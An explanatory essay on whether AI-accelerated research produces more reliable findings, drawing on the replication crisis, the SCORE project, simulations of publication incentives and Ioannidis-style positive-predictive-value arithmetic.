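# Does faster AI-driven science produce better science?

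## What do "faster" and "better" mean in science?

AI-driven science is research in which artificial intelligence does part of the work that scientists used to do themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read papers, write code and draft text. Specialised models each make one kind of prediction. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. An AI research agent carries out several steps of a study by itself, such as forming a hypothesis, writing code to test it and drawing a conclusion. In an automated laboratory, robots run the experiments. If software also chooses the next experiment, the laboratory is called "self-driving".

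Scientists took up AI tools quickly. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used AI in their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Google recruited them through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented. Still, hardly anyone disputes that some research tasks now take less time. It is much less clear whether the findings are more reliable, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "faster" and "better".

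### Which steps AI speeds up

A study usually begins with a question. The researcher designs a way to answer it, runs the experiment or collects the data, analyses the data and writes a paper. Other specialists review the paper before a journal accepts it, and sometimes another team repeats the study with new data, which is called replication. These steps don't always happen in order. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools across the whole research cycle, notes that a reviewer's objection can send researchers back to run more experiments.

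The most striking examples of speed come from the question step. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI research agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses with his team's own at the top, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Comparing two days with ten years overstates the speedup, because much of the decade went into proving the hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not do. The same article describes a case in which the AI's suggestions were tested. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three.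 In live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a tiny sample, but the result hints that AI could also speed up science by reducing the number of experiments wasted on bad ideas, which timing the question step would not measure.

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described what Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research, could do in data analysis and experimental design. A genome-wide association study, which searches many people's DNA for variants associated with a trait, can take months; in an early trial, Biomni did one in 20 minutes. It analysed more than 450 data files from wearable sensors in 35 minutes, a job estimated to take a human expert three weeks. It also designed a molecular cloning experiment, and in a blind evaluation its plan matched that of a researcher with more than five years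 of postdoctoral experience.

Automated systems can now produce papers quickly and at low cost. Kong and colleagues describe FARS, a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, about one every 2.3 hours. An earlier system, The AI Scientist, generated complete papers for roughly $15 each.

Scientists' everyday use of AI is more modest than these showpieces. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, of which the largest cluster was data analysis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions,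 although the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

Physical experiments have sped up far less, because cell cultures need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to run. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

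This matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of a project, and AI makes that step *s* times faster, the whole project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of literature review and hypothesis generation that together take up 5% of a project. Making them 100 times faster leaves 0.95 + 0.0005 of the original duration, a saving of just under 5%. Similarly, Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. If calendar time followed working time, instant analysis would still leave 72% of the project to do. But the law assumes that scientists keep doing the same mix of tasks. Choosing better experiments, as in Peltz's case, would also shorten the steps that AI doesn't speed up directly.

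"Faster" may refer to one task, to the whole path from a question to a settled answer, or to the number of papers a scientist publishes in a year. One of these can speed up without the others. In the Google survey, about 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later steps such as physical experiments, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

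### Reproducible, robust, replicable

A hypothetical study helps explain the vocabulary. A psychologist wants to know whether an afternoon nap improves memory. She shows 60 volunteers a list of 40 words, randomly assigns 30 to nap while the other 30 rest awake, and then counts the words each person recalls. The nappers recall three more words on average.

If a colleague reruns her code on her data and gets the same three words, the result is **reproducible**. If the advantage survives another defensible analysis of the same data, such as one that leaves out the volunteers who lay down but never fell asleep, the result is **robust**. Scientists also call a result robust if it survives reasonable changes to the experiment itself, such as a different list of words. If a new team repeats the study with new volunteers and its result agrees with the first, the finding is **replicable**.

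These meanings follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report that the US Congress requested, and the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). Older papers often swap the words. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that studies research practice, admits that it once called work that collected new data "reproducibility projects".

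A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the psychologist mixed up the labels of the two groups in her data file, her colleague will reproduce the mistake exactly. A replicable result can also be wrong, for example if the nappers had the quieter room in both studies. The Center for Open Science warns that "credible" does not mean "true". Its SCORE programme, which tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences, precisely reproduced only about half of the claims it tried to reproduce, and about half held up with new data. A failed replication does not always mean that somebody made a mistake. If naps help students but not pensioners, a team studying students and a team studying pensioners can get different results, which would show that the effect depends on who is studied.

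### How chance produces findings

Three extra words could be luck. To judge this, researchers compute a **p-value**, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if naps had no effect. If scores in the nap study have a standard deviation of about five words, the p-value is roughly 0.02. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05, so when there is no effect to find, about one study in twenty will still report one, which is a **false positive**. The chance that a significant finding is false also depends on the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, although people often misread the p-value as that chance. A significant result for a far-fetched idea therefore deserves less trust than the same result for a likely one.

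A study can also miss a real effect. **Statistical power** is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. If naps truly add two words, the psychologist's study with 30 people in each group has a power of only about one third, and she would need about 100 in each group to reach the usual target of 80%. Low power can also exaggerate effects. In the small study, only a difference of about 2.6 words or more counts as significant, so any significant result she published would overstate the true effect of two words. Researchers who test other people's claims try to avoid this problem. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size.

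If twenty laboratories test naps and naps do nothing, on average one laboratory will get a significant difference, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If journals publish that study while the null results go unpublished, the literature will support an effect that does not exist. This is **publication bias**, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. A single laboratory can create a similar bias, also without faking data, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the answer it wants, a practice known as specification search or p-hacking.

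### Four senses of "better"

People who hope AI will make science better may want different things. Some want a higher share of findings to be true, so a reader who opens a journal at random is less likely to be misled. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value. Others want more true findings in total, even if there are more false ones too. Others want more important findings, since a true result may be trivial. Some care most about how quickly science corrects its errors, because they think mistakes do little harm if they are short-lived. The number of papers is easier to count than any of these, but it doesn't measure them.

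A change can improve one and worsen another. Imagine a field before and after it adopts AI:

- Before: 10 positive findings a year, of which 8 are true (80%).
- After: 40 positive findings a year, of which 20 are true (50%).

The field now produces two and a half times as many true findings, but a finding picked at random is as likely to be false as true. Correction also gets worse. Suppose other teams can check ten findings a year and their checks are always right. Before the change, they catch both false findings. Afterwards, they can check only a quarter of the output, so on average they catch 5 of the 20 false findings, and 15 remain in circulation. The two lines don't show how important the findings are.

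Whether this is progress depends on who uses the findings. A drug company looking for leads may prefer the second situation, because it will test every candidate anyway and wants as many good ones as possible. A doctor who has to act on a published result without repeating the trial is better off in the first.

### Two opposed expectations

Some people expect machines to make science more reliable. People mislabel files, tire of tedious checks and lean towards the analysis that favours their own idea. Software can record every step and easily run it again. Human-run science is also less reproducible than outsiders tend to assume. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers from the journal *Science* and could reproduce only 26% of them. An agent that reran such calculations before publication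 would find many problems. Mathematics has largely achieved this reliability, because a program such as Lean checks a formal proof step by step, and readers need to trust only the checker and the wording of the theorem. But software also repeats its own mistakes, so rerunning the same software many times may add little evidence beyond the first run.

The opposite expectation is that AI will produce results faster than scientists can check them, making science less reliable. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that AI may produce a derivation or a data analysis within moments, while finding out whether it is right can mean reading the original sources, consulting an expert or running an experiment. Even a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Incentives add to the problem. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) argues that universities and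 funders judge scientists by publication counts and grants, which are markers of production, and that AI helps people do well under that system whether or not knowledge advances.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a scope, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so their case lends little support to the fear that AI output is mostly rubbish. But sound and unsound results look alike at first, and somebody has to tell them apart.

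Both sides can accept all of this evidence. They disagree about whether verification cost, the time and money needed to find out if a claimed result is correct, will fall as fast as the cost of producing results, and whether anyone will pay for checking once it is affordable. The Google survey is mildly encouraging about the first question. Checking the AI's work uses up over a quarter of the hours gained for 46% of the scientists who reported a time saving, and a quarter or less for the others. The survey did not measure whether they check enough. Journals have always relied on authors to check their work before submitting it, and Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that extra review cannot make up for checks the authors never did.

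## What did the replication crisis show about research that rewards quantity?

In 2011 a leading psychology journal published experiments in which university students seemed to foresee the choices of a random number generator. The psychologist who ran them used his field's standard methods. If those methods could yield evidence of clairvoyance, they could also yield false findings that nobody would think to doubt. Correcting such findings was hard because journals preferred new results. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, report that until shortly before they wrote, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* refused to publish failed replications of studies it had printed. When groups of researchers began to repeat published studies systematically, so many attempts failed that people started to speak of a replication crisis.

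### Repeating published studies

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. It found statistically significant effects in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. Another team tried the same in preclinical cancer biology, the experiments on cells and animals that come before trials in patients. By 2021 the team had completed 50 of the 193 planned experiments, partly because the original papers left out details needed to repeat them. Where the original papers had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller.

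Each of these projects covered a single field, whereas SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) covered six: business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it, partly to learn whether people or software could predict which claims would hold up. The replication results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Research teams started replications of 198 papers from a random selection of 1,500 published between 2009 and 2018. They finished 164, which came from 54 journals and contained 274 positive claims. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. Reviewers examined each plan before the work began. The sample's main weakness is that teams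 took on studies they could afford to repeat, so costly research may replicate at a different rate.

Replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). If each paper counts once, the figure is 49.3%. Replications found no significant effect for 40.4% of papers and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 9.7%. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but SCORE repeated only 13 education papers, and chance could easily explain differences of this size.

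The effects also shrank. The SCORE team expressed them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

The share of replications that succeed depends on how success is measured. SCORE used thirteen measures, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and the replication and testing whether the combined effect differed from zero. This test is generous because every original was positive. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original estimate lay within the replication's margin of error. This test is strict because a large replication has a narrow margin, and a replication can fail it by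 finding a bigger effect than the original.

In *Evaluation of replication success* (September 2026), van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás calculated how well such criteria would work on pairs of studies as large as SCORE's if the true effects were known. They found that one original and one replication often provide too little information for a verdict, mainly because the originals are small. They preferred to estimate the size of each effect from both studies together, correcting for the original having been selected for statistical significance. The method they judged best gave an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.30 in the originals and 0.15 in the replications, and detected some effect in 72.9% of the pairs. It assumes that both studies measure the same underlying effect, which may not hold. But if its estimates are roughly right, many of the claims that failed to replicate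 were exaggerated rather than wholly false.

### What a failed replication proves

Effects would shrink somewhat in replications even if every scientist were honest and careful. If naps truly add two words, the statistically significant results from nap studies with 30 volunteers in each group will average about 3.4 words. If journals publish only those results, the effect will seem to shrink by about 40% in faithful replications, which will average two words. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

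SCORE repeated only positive claims, so some of this was inevitable. The team recorded every claim in 200 of the papers, and 89.6% of those 3,066 claims were significant. SCORE's rule therefore excluded few candidates, and most of the filtering must have happened before publication.

An inflated effect size in the original study can also make a replication fail, even when the effect is real. A team that expects a three-word benefit needs about 44 people in each group for 80% power. If the real benefit is two words, that study will miss it slightly more than half the time. SCORE's replications were larger but still had this problem. A study with their median sample of 545 would almost never miss a correlation of 0.25, the median in the originals, but would miss a correlation of 0.10, the median in the replications, about a third of the time.

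Changed circumstances can also make a study hard to repeat. The SCORE team gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered, and a team that guesses wrong will test a different claim. Replicators also make ordinary mistakes. McElreath and Smaldino showed mathematically in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (2015) that whatever makes first findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable, so a single replication rarely settles a question.

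### The same data, a different answer

Other SCORE teams asked whether published results would hold up without collecting new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors for only about 24%. Of the papers they could test, just over half reproduced precisely, and nearly three-quarters reproduced at least approximately, which for effects meant within 15% of the published figure. The share that reproduced precisely was 75% when the authors had shared both data and code, 43% when they had shared only data, and 11% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. If the papers that nobody could test count as failures, only 17.5% of the sample reproduced even approximately.

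About 70% of the papers tested from journals with a data-sharing rule reproduced precisely, compared with 40% from journals without one. The rule may not be the reason, because most journals that had one were in economics and political science, which may differ from other fields in other ways. Still, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* is consistent with the rule helping. It reran the analyses of 110 articles from leading journals that require shared data and code, and more than 85% of the claims reproduced.

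Robustness was a harder test. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from 100 studies to 457 analysts, at least five for each study, and asked them to test the original claim in whatever way they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. But all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies. About a third of the new effect sizes fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, a margin equal to a quarter of a word in the nap study.

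Inexperience does not seem to explain the spread, since analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no more likely to agree with the original studies. Experiments held up better than observational studies, which give analysts more choices. The team had also left out of the 100 studies papers whose original analysis failed when SCORE reran it.

### Small studies, missing results and long publication lists

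Researchers usually blame the crisis on small samples, specification search, publication bias and careers built on paper counts. The evidence for small samples is good. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24% and did not improve over that period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned about low power in 1962.

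If studies detect small effects only a quarter of the time but nine in ten published claims are significant, publication bias must have kept many null results out of the literature, unless scientists mostly study large effects. SCORE's replications suggest that they don't. Specification search is harder to detect. Aczel and colleagues found that reanalyses gave smaller effects than the originals on average, as one would expect if researchers had picked the analysis that best supported their idea. The team notes that reanalysts could also be biased in the other direction, since they may enjoy overturning a published result.

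Rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish could encourage these habits. A scientist with a fixed budget can run one large study or several small ones, and the small ones offer more chances of a significant, publishable result. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) cites a mathematical model by Andrew Higginson and Marcus Munafò in which researchers do best in their careers by running small studies with only 10–40% power. Half of the studies they published would then reach wrong conclusions.

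Scientists are under real pressure to publish, but the evidence that this pressure causes unreliable findings is much weaker. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures on junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, and those hired in 2013 had 22. Publication lists have lengthened partly because papers have more co-authors. Cohen found low statistical power in 1962, when there was less competition for jobs, so counting papers cannot be the only cause. Scientists who misunderstand statistics, or cannot afford more participants, would run the same small studies even if nobody counted their papers. SCORE recorded how often findings failed, but it did not compare scientists under strong and weak pressure to publish. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive,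 which is why they built a simulation.

### Bad science without bad scientists

Their simulation contains 100 laboratories, none of which cheats. Each has a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. Effort covers everything a laboratory does to avoid false positives, such as careful design and clean data. Effort takes time, so in each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. A laboratory's false-positive rate is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). The laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the conventional false-positive rate of 5%.

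One round of the simulation goes like this:

1. Each laboratory that starts a study picks a new hypothesis, which has a one in ten chance of being true.
2. If the result is positive, the laboratory publishes it and earns a point. Negative results never appear.
3. One laboratory closes: the program picks ten at random and removes the oldest.
4. A new laboratory opens: the program picks ten at random, and the newcomer copies the methods of the one with the most points. Occasionally the copy differs slightly from the parent.

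Smaldino and McElreath ran their simulation of competing laboratories 50 times, for a million steps each. When statistical power stayed fixed and effort could vary, effort fell to its minimum. Laboratories that took slightly less care published slightly more, so new laboratories copied them, and the next generation started from a lower standard. This happened without any laboratory having to notice the incentive or respond to it. They compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe, whose neck grew longer over generations without any individual giraffe stretching its own.

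The two formulas show how strong the pull is. For one laboratory over 1,000 time steps, they give these averages:

| Effort | Papers | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (start) | 78 | 50 | 28 | 64% |
| 10 | 256 | 64 | 192 | 25% |
| 1 (minimum) | 680 | 80 | 600 | 12% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes 60% more true findings, because it runs more studies and, in this model, carelessness does not reduce statistical power. Judged only by the total number of true findings, the decline is an improvement, but seven in eight papers now report false findings.

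The careless laboratory publishes more only partly because careful work takes longer. If careful work were just as fast, the careless laboratory would still publish more than five times as much, because more of its studies come out positive. In this model, a tool that only made careful research faster would narrow the gap but not close it, as long as journals accepted only positive results.

Smaldino and McElreath then let their simulated laboratories repeat each other's studies. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned from that finding. Effort still collapsed, because some careless laboratories always escaped being checked, and those published the most. Making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline.

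*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how an independent programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written description without first looking at the original code. The main results matched, but the rebuild exposed a bug. In the runs where the habit of replicating could itself evolve, the original program had ignored each laboratory's own replication rate. With the bug fixed, replication at first spread until nearly every study was a repeat, because replications were certain to be published. But these repeats were low-effort, and once effort had fallen far enough, new findings became more rewarding again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and the conclusion stood. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple review of the code would have caught the mistake.

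### How far the model applies

The result depends on strong assumptions. Journals in the model print every new positive result and no negative ones, and nobody who hires a scientist reads the papers. Under those rules, decline is close to guaranteed. Researchers who built a related simulation recall, in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, that a reviewer found its main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". Smaldino and McElreath would accept part of this criticism. They wanted to test whether the argument was logically sound, since an explanation that fails even in theory cannot be right. Such a simulation can't show how much of the real problem the mechanism explains.

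Real science is also more reliable than the simulated kind. In the simulation, only one published finding in eight is true at minimum effort, whereas about half of SCORE's papers replicated, and a failed replication doesn't prove a claim false. SCORE also found no significant trend in replication rates between 2009 and 2018. Ten years may be too short to reveal a slow decline, but something may also be counteracting it, such as referees who reject sloppy work or colleagues who remember who was wrong.

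Some scholars think "crisis" is the wrong word. The philosopher Uljana Feest argued in 2019 that replication is overrated, because psychologists are often unsure what an experiment measures, and repeating it does not tell them. The SCORE team is also cautious, because nobody knows what the ideal replication rate would be. A field that explores unlikely ideas should expect many false leads and an occasional big discovery, while officials who base a policy on a finding need it to hold. The team thinks the real problem is that people treat published findings as more certain than they are. SCORE's numbers fit this view better than they fit talk of collapse. But this overconfidence is hard to correct when, according to an estimate cited by Smaldino and McElreath, researchers replicate less than 1% of psychological studies.

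*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2021) extended the 2016 model by letting simulated laboratories spend effort on theory, and so choose hypotheses that were more likely to be true. Laboratories returned to high effort, and false positives fell to the lowest level that their methods allowed, even without replication. The formulas of the 2016 model suggest a reason. The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the careful one when one hypothesis in ten is true, but less than three times as much when half are true, because the careful laboratory then finds many real effects to publish. The harm done by rewarding quantity therefore depends partly on how likely hypotheses are to be true before anyone tests them.

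## Does testing more hypotheses yield more truth or more error?

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its studies have 80% power, so it detects 80 of the true effects. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also give positive results. Only 64% of the laboratory's 125 positive findings are therefore true, even though nobody made a mistake or broke a rule.

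### The share of findings that are true

That 64% is the laboratory's positive predictive value. The same arithmetic works for any laboratory or field:

Positive predictive value = (power × base rate) / (power × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Here, true positives make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of all tests and false positives make up 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64% of positive results are true. Methodologists had published this calculation before, but *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made it famous.

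Now suppose automation lets the laboratory test 10,000 hypotheses. Because it had already tested its best ideas, only 2% of the 10,000 are true. The laboratory detects 160 of the 200 true effects and gets 490 false positives. It has twice as many true findings as before, but the share of its findings that are true has fallen from 64% to 25%.

Reliability fell because the base rate fell, not because the laboratory ran more tests. The number of tests does not appear in the formula. If 10% of the 10,000 hypotheses had been true, the laboratory would have found 800 true effects and 450 false ones, so 64% of its findings would still have been true. If the 10,000 include the original 1,000, the original findings are as reliable as before, while the 9,000 added hypotheses produce 80 true findings and 445 false ones. A reader who cannot tell the two groups apart has to apply the lower combined reliability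 to every finding.

It therefore matters how far automation lowers the base rate, but base rates are hard to measure even for human ideas. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, cite estimates of 20% for cognitive psychology and 9% for social psychology, which would help explain why social psychology replicates less well. For AI-generated ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes asking researchers to rate the likelihood that AI-proposed hypotheses about their own research puzzles are true. These ratings measure expert opinion and may differ from the share of hypotheses that would survive a test.

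The formula is easier to use with odds. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the odds after a positive result are the prior odds multiplied by power and divided by the false positive rate. In the example, power is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.05, so each positive result multiplies the odds by 16. A positive result raised the odds that a hypothesis was true from 1:9 to 16:9 before automation, but only from 1:49 to 16:49 afterward. A single positive result makes a hypothesis more likely true than false only if the prior odds were better than 1:16, a base rate of about 6%.

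### Repeating the positives

A second positive result multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 16 again. If the laboratory retests all 650 of its positive findings once, 128 of the 160 true ones pass, and so do about 25 of the 490 false ones. This takes only 6.5% more tests, and 84% of the findings that pass are true. However, 32 true findings fail the second test by chance.

Repeating the tests takes little extra work here because the first round has already discarded 9,350 hypotheses. McElreath and Smaldino found the same advantage in their mathematical model of replication. When scientists in the model published every null result for a new hypothesis, replicators wasted most of their effort on ideas that were probably false. But publishing failed replications helped a great deal, and a failed replication was typically more informative than a successful one.

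Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how likely a hypothesis is to be true when ten teams test it and some get positive results. If the odds start at 1 to 10 and power is 80%, a hypothesis with at least one positive result has about a 20% chance of being true. With at least three positive results, the chance is 90%, or 74% if power is only 20%. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, the chance is below 1% even with three positive results. These figures assume that all ten teams report their results.

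### Flaws that survive repetition

The 84% figure also depends on the second run making its errors independently of the first. Suppose instead that 100 of the 490 false positives come from a flaw in both runs, such as a contaminated chemical or a bug in the analysis code. All 100 pass the second run. Of the other 390, about 20 pass by chance. The laboratory now has 128 true findings and about 120 false ones, so only 52% are true. A third run would lower that share slightly, because it would lose another fifth of the true findings and none of the 100 false ones caused by the flaw.

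Clever Hans was a horse that became famous in the early twentieth century for answering arithmetic questions with taps of its hoof. It was reading unconscious cues from the questioner. Asking more questions in the same way would only have produced more correct answers. A test in which the questioner does not know the answer exposes this kind of flaw.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use the story of the horse to explain a problem with generative AI. Positive results that share a model, a shortcut or contaminated data are correlated, so after a while more of them add almost no evidence. Their main example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. An image generator can fill in a realistic picture even if the brain signal contributes very little. In their illustrative figures, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious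 one 90% of the time, so realism multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the software must produce an image that identifies the right picture among 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, so success would multiply the odds by 90.

Even the identification test can give misleading results if it shares a flaw with the software. In one reanalysis, images scored about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the test used the same image features that the software had used to build them. On an independent measure, they did little better than chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they took part in this reanalysis, which was still under review.

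They recommend negative controls, in which a laboratory runs its whole procedure where the effect cannot exist and counts how often it still looks successful. The laboratory in the example could send blank samples through its pipeline. If about 5% came back positive, that would be ordinary chance, but the same blanks coming back positive in every run would reveal a shared flaw. Another remedy is to have a different team repeat the experiment with different equipment and code. If that removed the shared flaw entirely, the share of true findings would return to 84%.

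### What selective reporting does

So far we have assumed that the laboratory reports its results honestly. Ioannidis added a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. One cause of this bias is specification search.

If *u* is 10%, the laboratory's effective power rises from 80% to 82%, because bias also leads it to report some true effects it would otherwise miss. But its false positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. Before automation, it would report 82 true findings and about 131 false ones, so 39% of its findings would be true, down from 64% without bias. After automation, it would report 164 true findings and 1,421 false ones, so only 10% would be true. If another team then repeated all the positive results without bias, 65% of the findings that replicated would be true, compared with about 40% if the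 same biased researchers repeated them.

Ulrich and Miller are less worried about such practices. They agree that a researcher who runs up to eight experiments and reports only a successful one raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 34%. But the researcher also becomes more likely to detect a real effect, which partly offsets the increase in false positives. They conclude that low replication rates come mainly from low base rates. Their argument works best for studies with low power. At a base rate of 10% and a power of 20%, eight attempts lower the share of positive findings that are true only from 31% to 22%. At a power of 80%, there is little power left to gain, and the share falls from 64% to 25%. Automation makes extra attempts almost free, and they lower this share most in laboratories whose studies already had high power.

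### Are most published findings false?

Ioannidis claimed that one could prove that most claimed research findings are false. He applied his formula for the probability that a finding is true to nine kinds of study, choosing the power, prior odds and bias for each. A finding from a good randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working was 85% likely to be true. For a large exploratory study in epidemiology, with prior odds of 1 to 10 and a bias of 30%, the probability was 20%. It was below 50% for seven of the nine kinds.

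Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. The only kinds of study whose findings came out more likely true than false were those to which he had given a prior chance of 50% or more. They said this happened because he treated every significant result alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05, and added a bias term that drastically weakened the evidence from every study. They also rejected his claim that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question, arguing that more studies produce more false positives but don't raise the share of positive results that are false.

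Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his hot-field calculation concerned the chance that at least one of several teams gets a positive result, which is the result readers see if teams hide their null results. He agreed that having many teams is an advantage if they publish everything and the results are combined. He also showed that bias limits reliability. Even with perfect power and no chance errors, the share of positive findings that are true cannot exceed 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*), where *u* is the bias and *R* is the prior odds. With a bias of 10%, the automated laboratory could never get above 17%, however large it made its studies. To pass 50%, *u* has to be smaller than *R*, which for this laboratory means below about 2%.

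Ioannidis had assumed his base rates, so other researchers tried to estimate the share of false findings from published results. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (Jager and Leek, 2013) collected p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical journals. When there is no real effect, significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas real effects produce many p-values close to zero. From the mix of these two patterns, the paper estimated that 14% of the reported positives were false. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) used a different method and estimated 13%.

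These estimates depend on which p-values journals publish. *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (Cao, Yi and Habiger, 2026) estimates that about 19% of positive results in *The Lancet* are false if journals treat all significant results alike. The share rises to about 30% if results with p-values below 0.025 are two and a half times as likely to be published as those between 0.025 and 0.05. For psychology, the paper cites estimates of 35% and 48%, which also used replications and imply that only 7–11% of the hypotheses tested were true.

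Another objection is that hypotheses are rarely simply true or false, because effects come in all sizes. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated fields with a continuous range of effects and counted an effect as true if it exceeded a chosen minimum. Their results were similar to Ioannidis's or slightly worse. For the good randomised trial, the share of positive findings that were true fell from 85% to 76% in the simulation where small effects were most common.

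Ioannidis's arithmetic is better supported than his title's claim that most published research findings are false. Most findings are false in a field where few of the hypotheses tested are true, studies are small and reporting is selective, but the evidence does not show that leading medical journals fit this description. Exploratory work is more likely to fit it, and large-scale automation makes exploratory work easier.

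### Stricter thresholds

A laboratory that expects many false positives can demand stronger evidence. Benjamin and many colleagues proposed in 2017 that researchers lower the usual threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005. But a lower threshold makes real effects easier to miss. A study with 80% power at 0.05 would have about 50% power at 0.005 if its size stayed the same.

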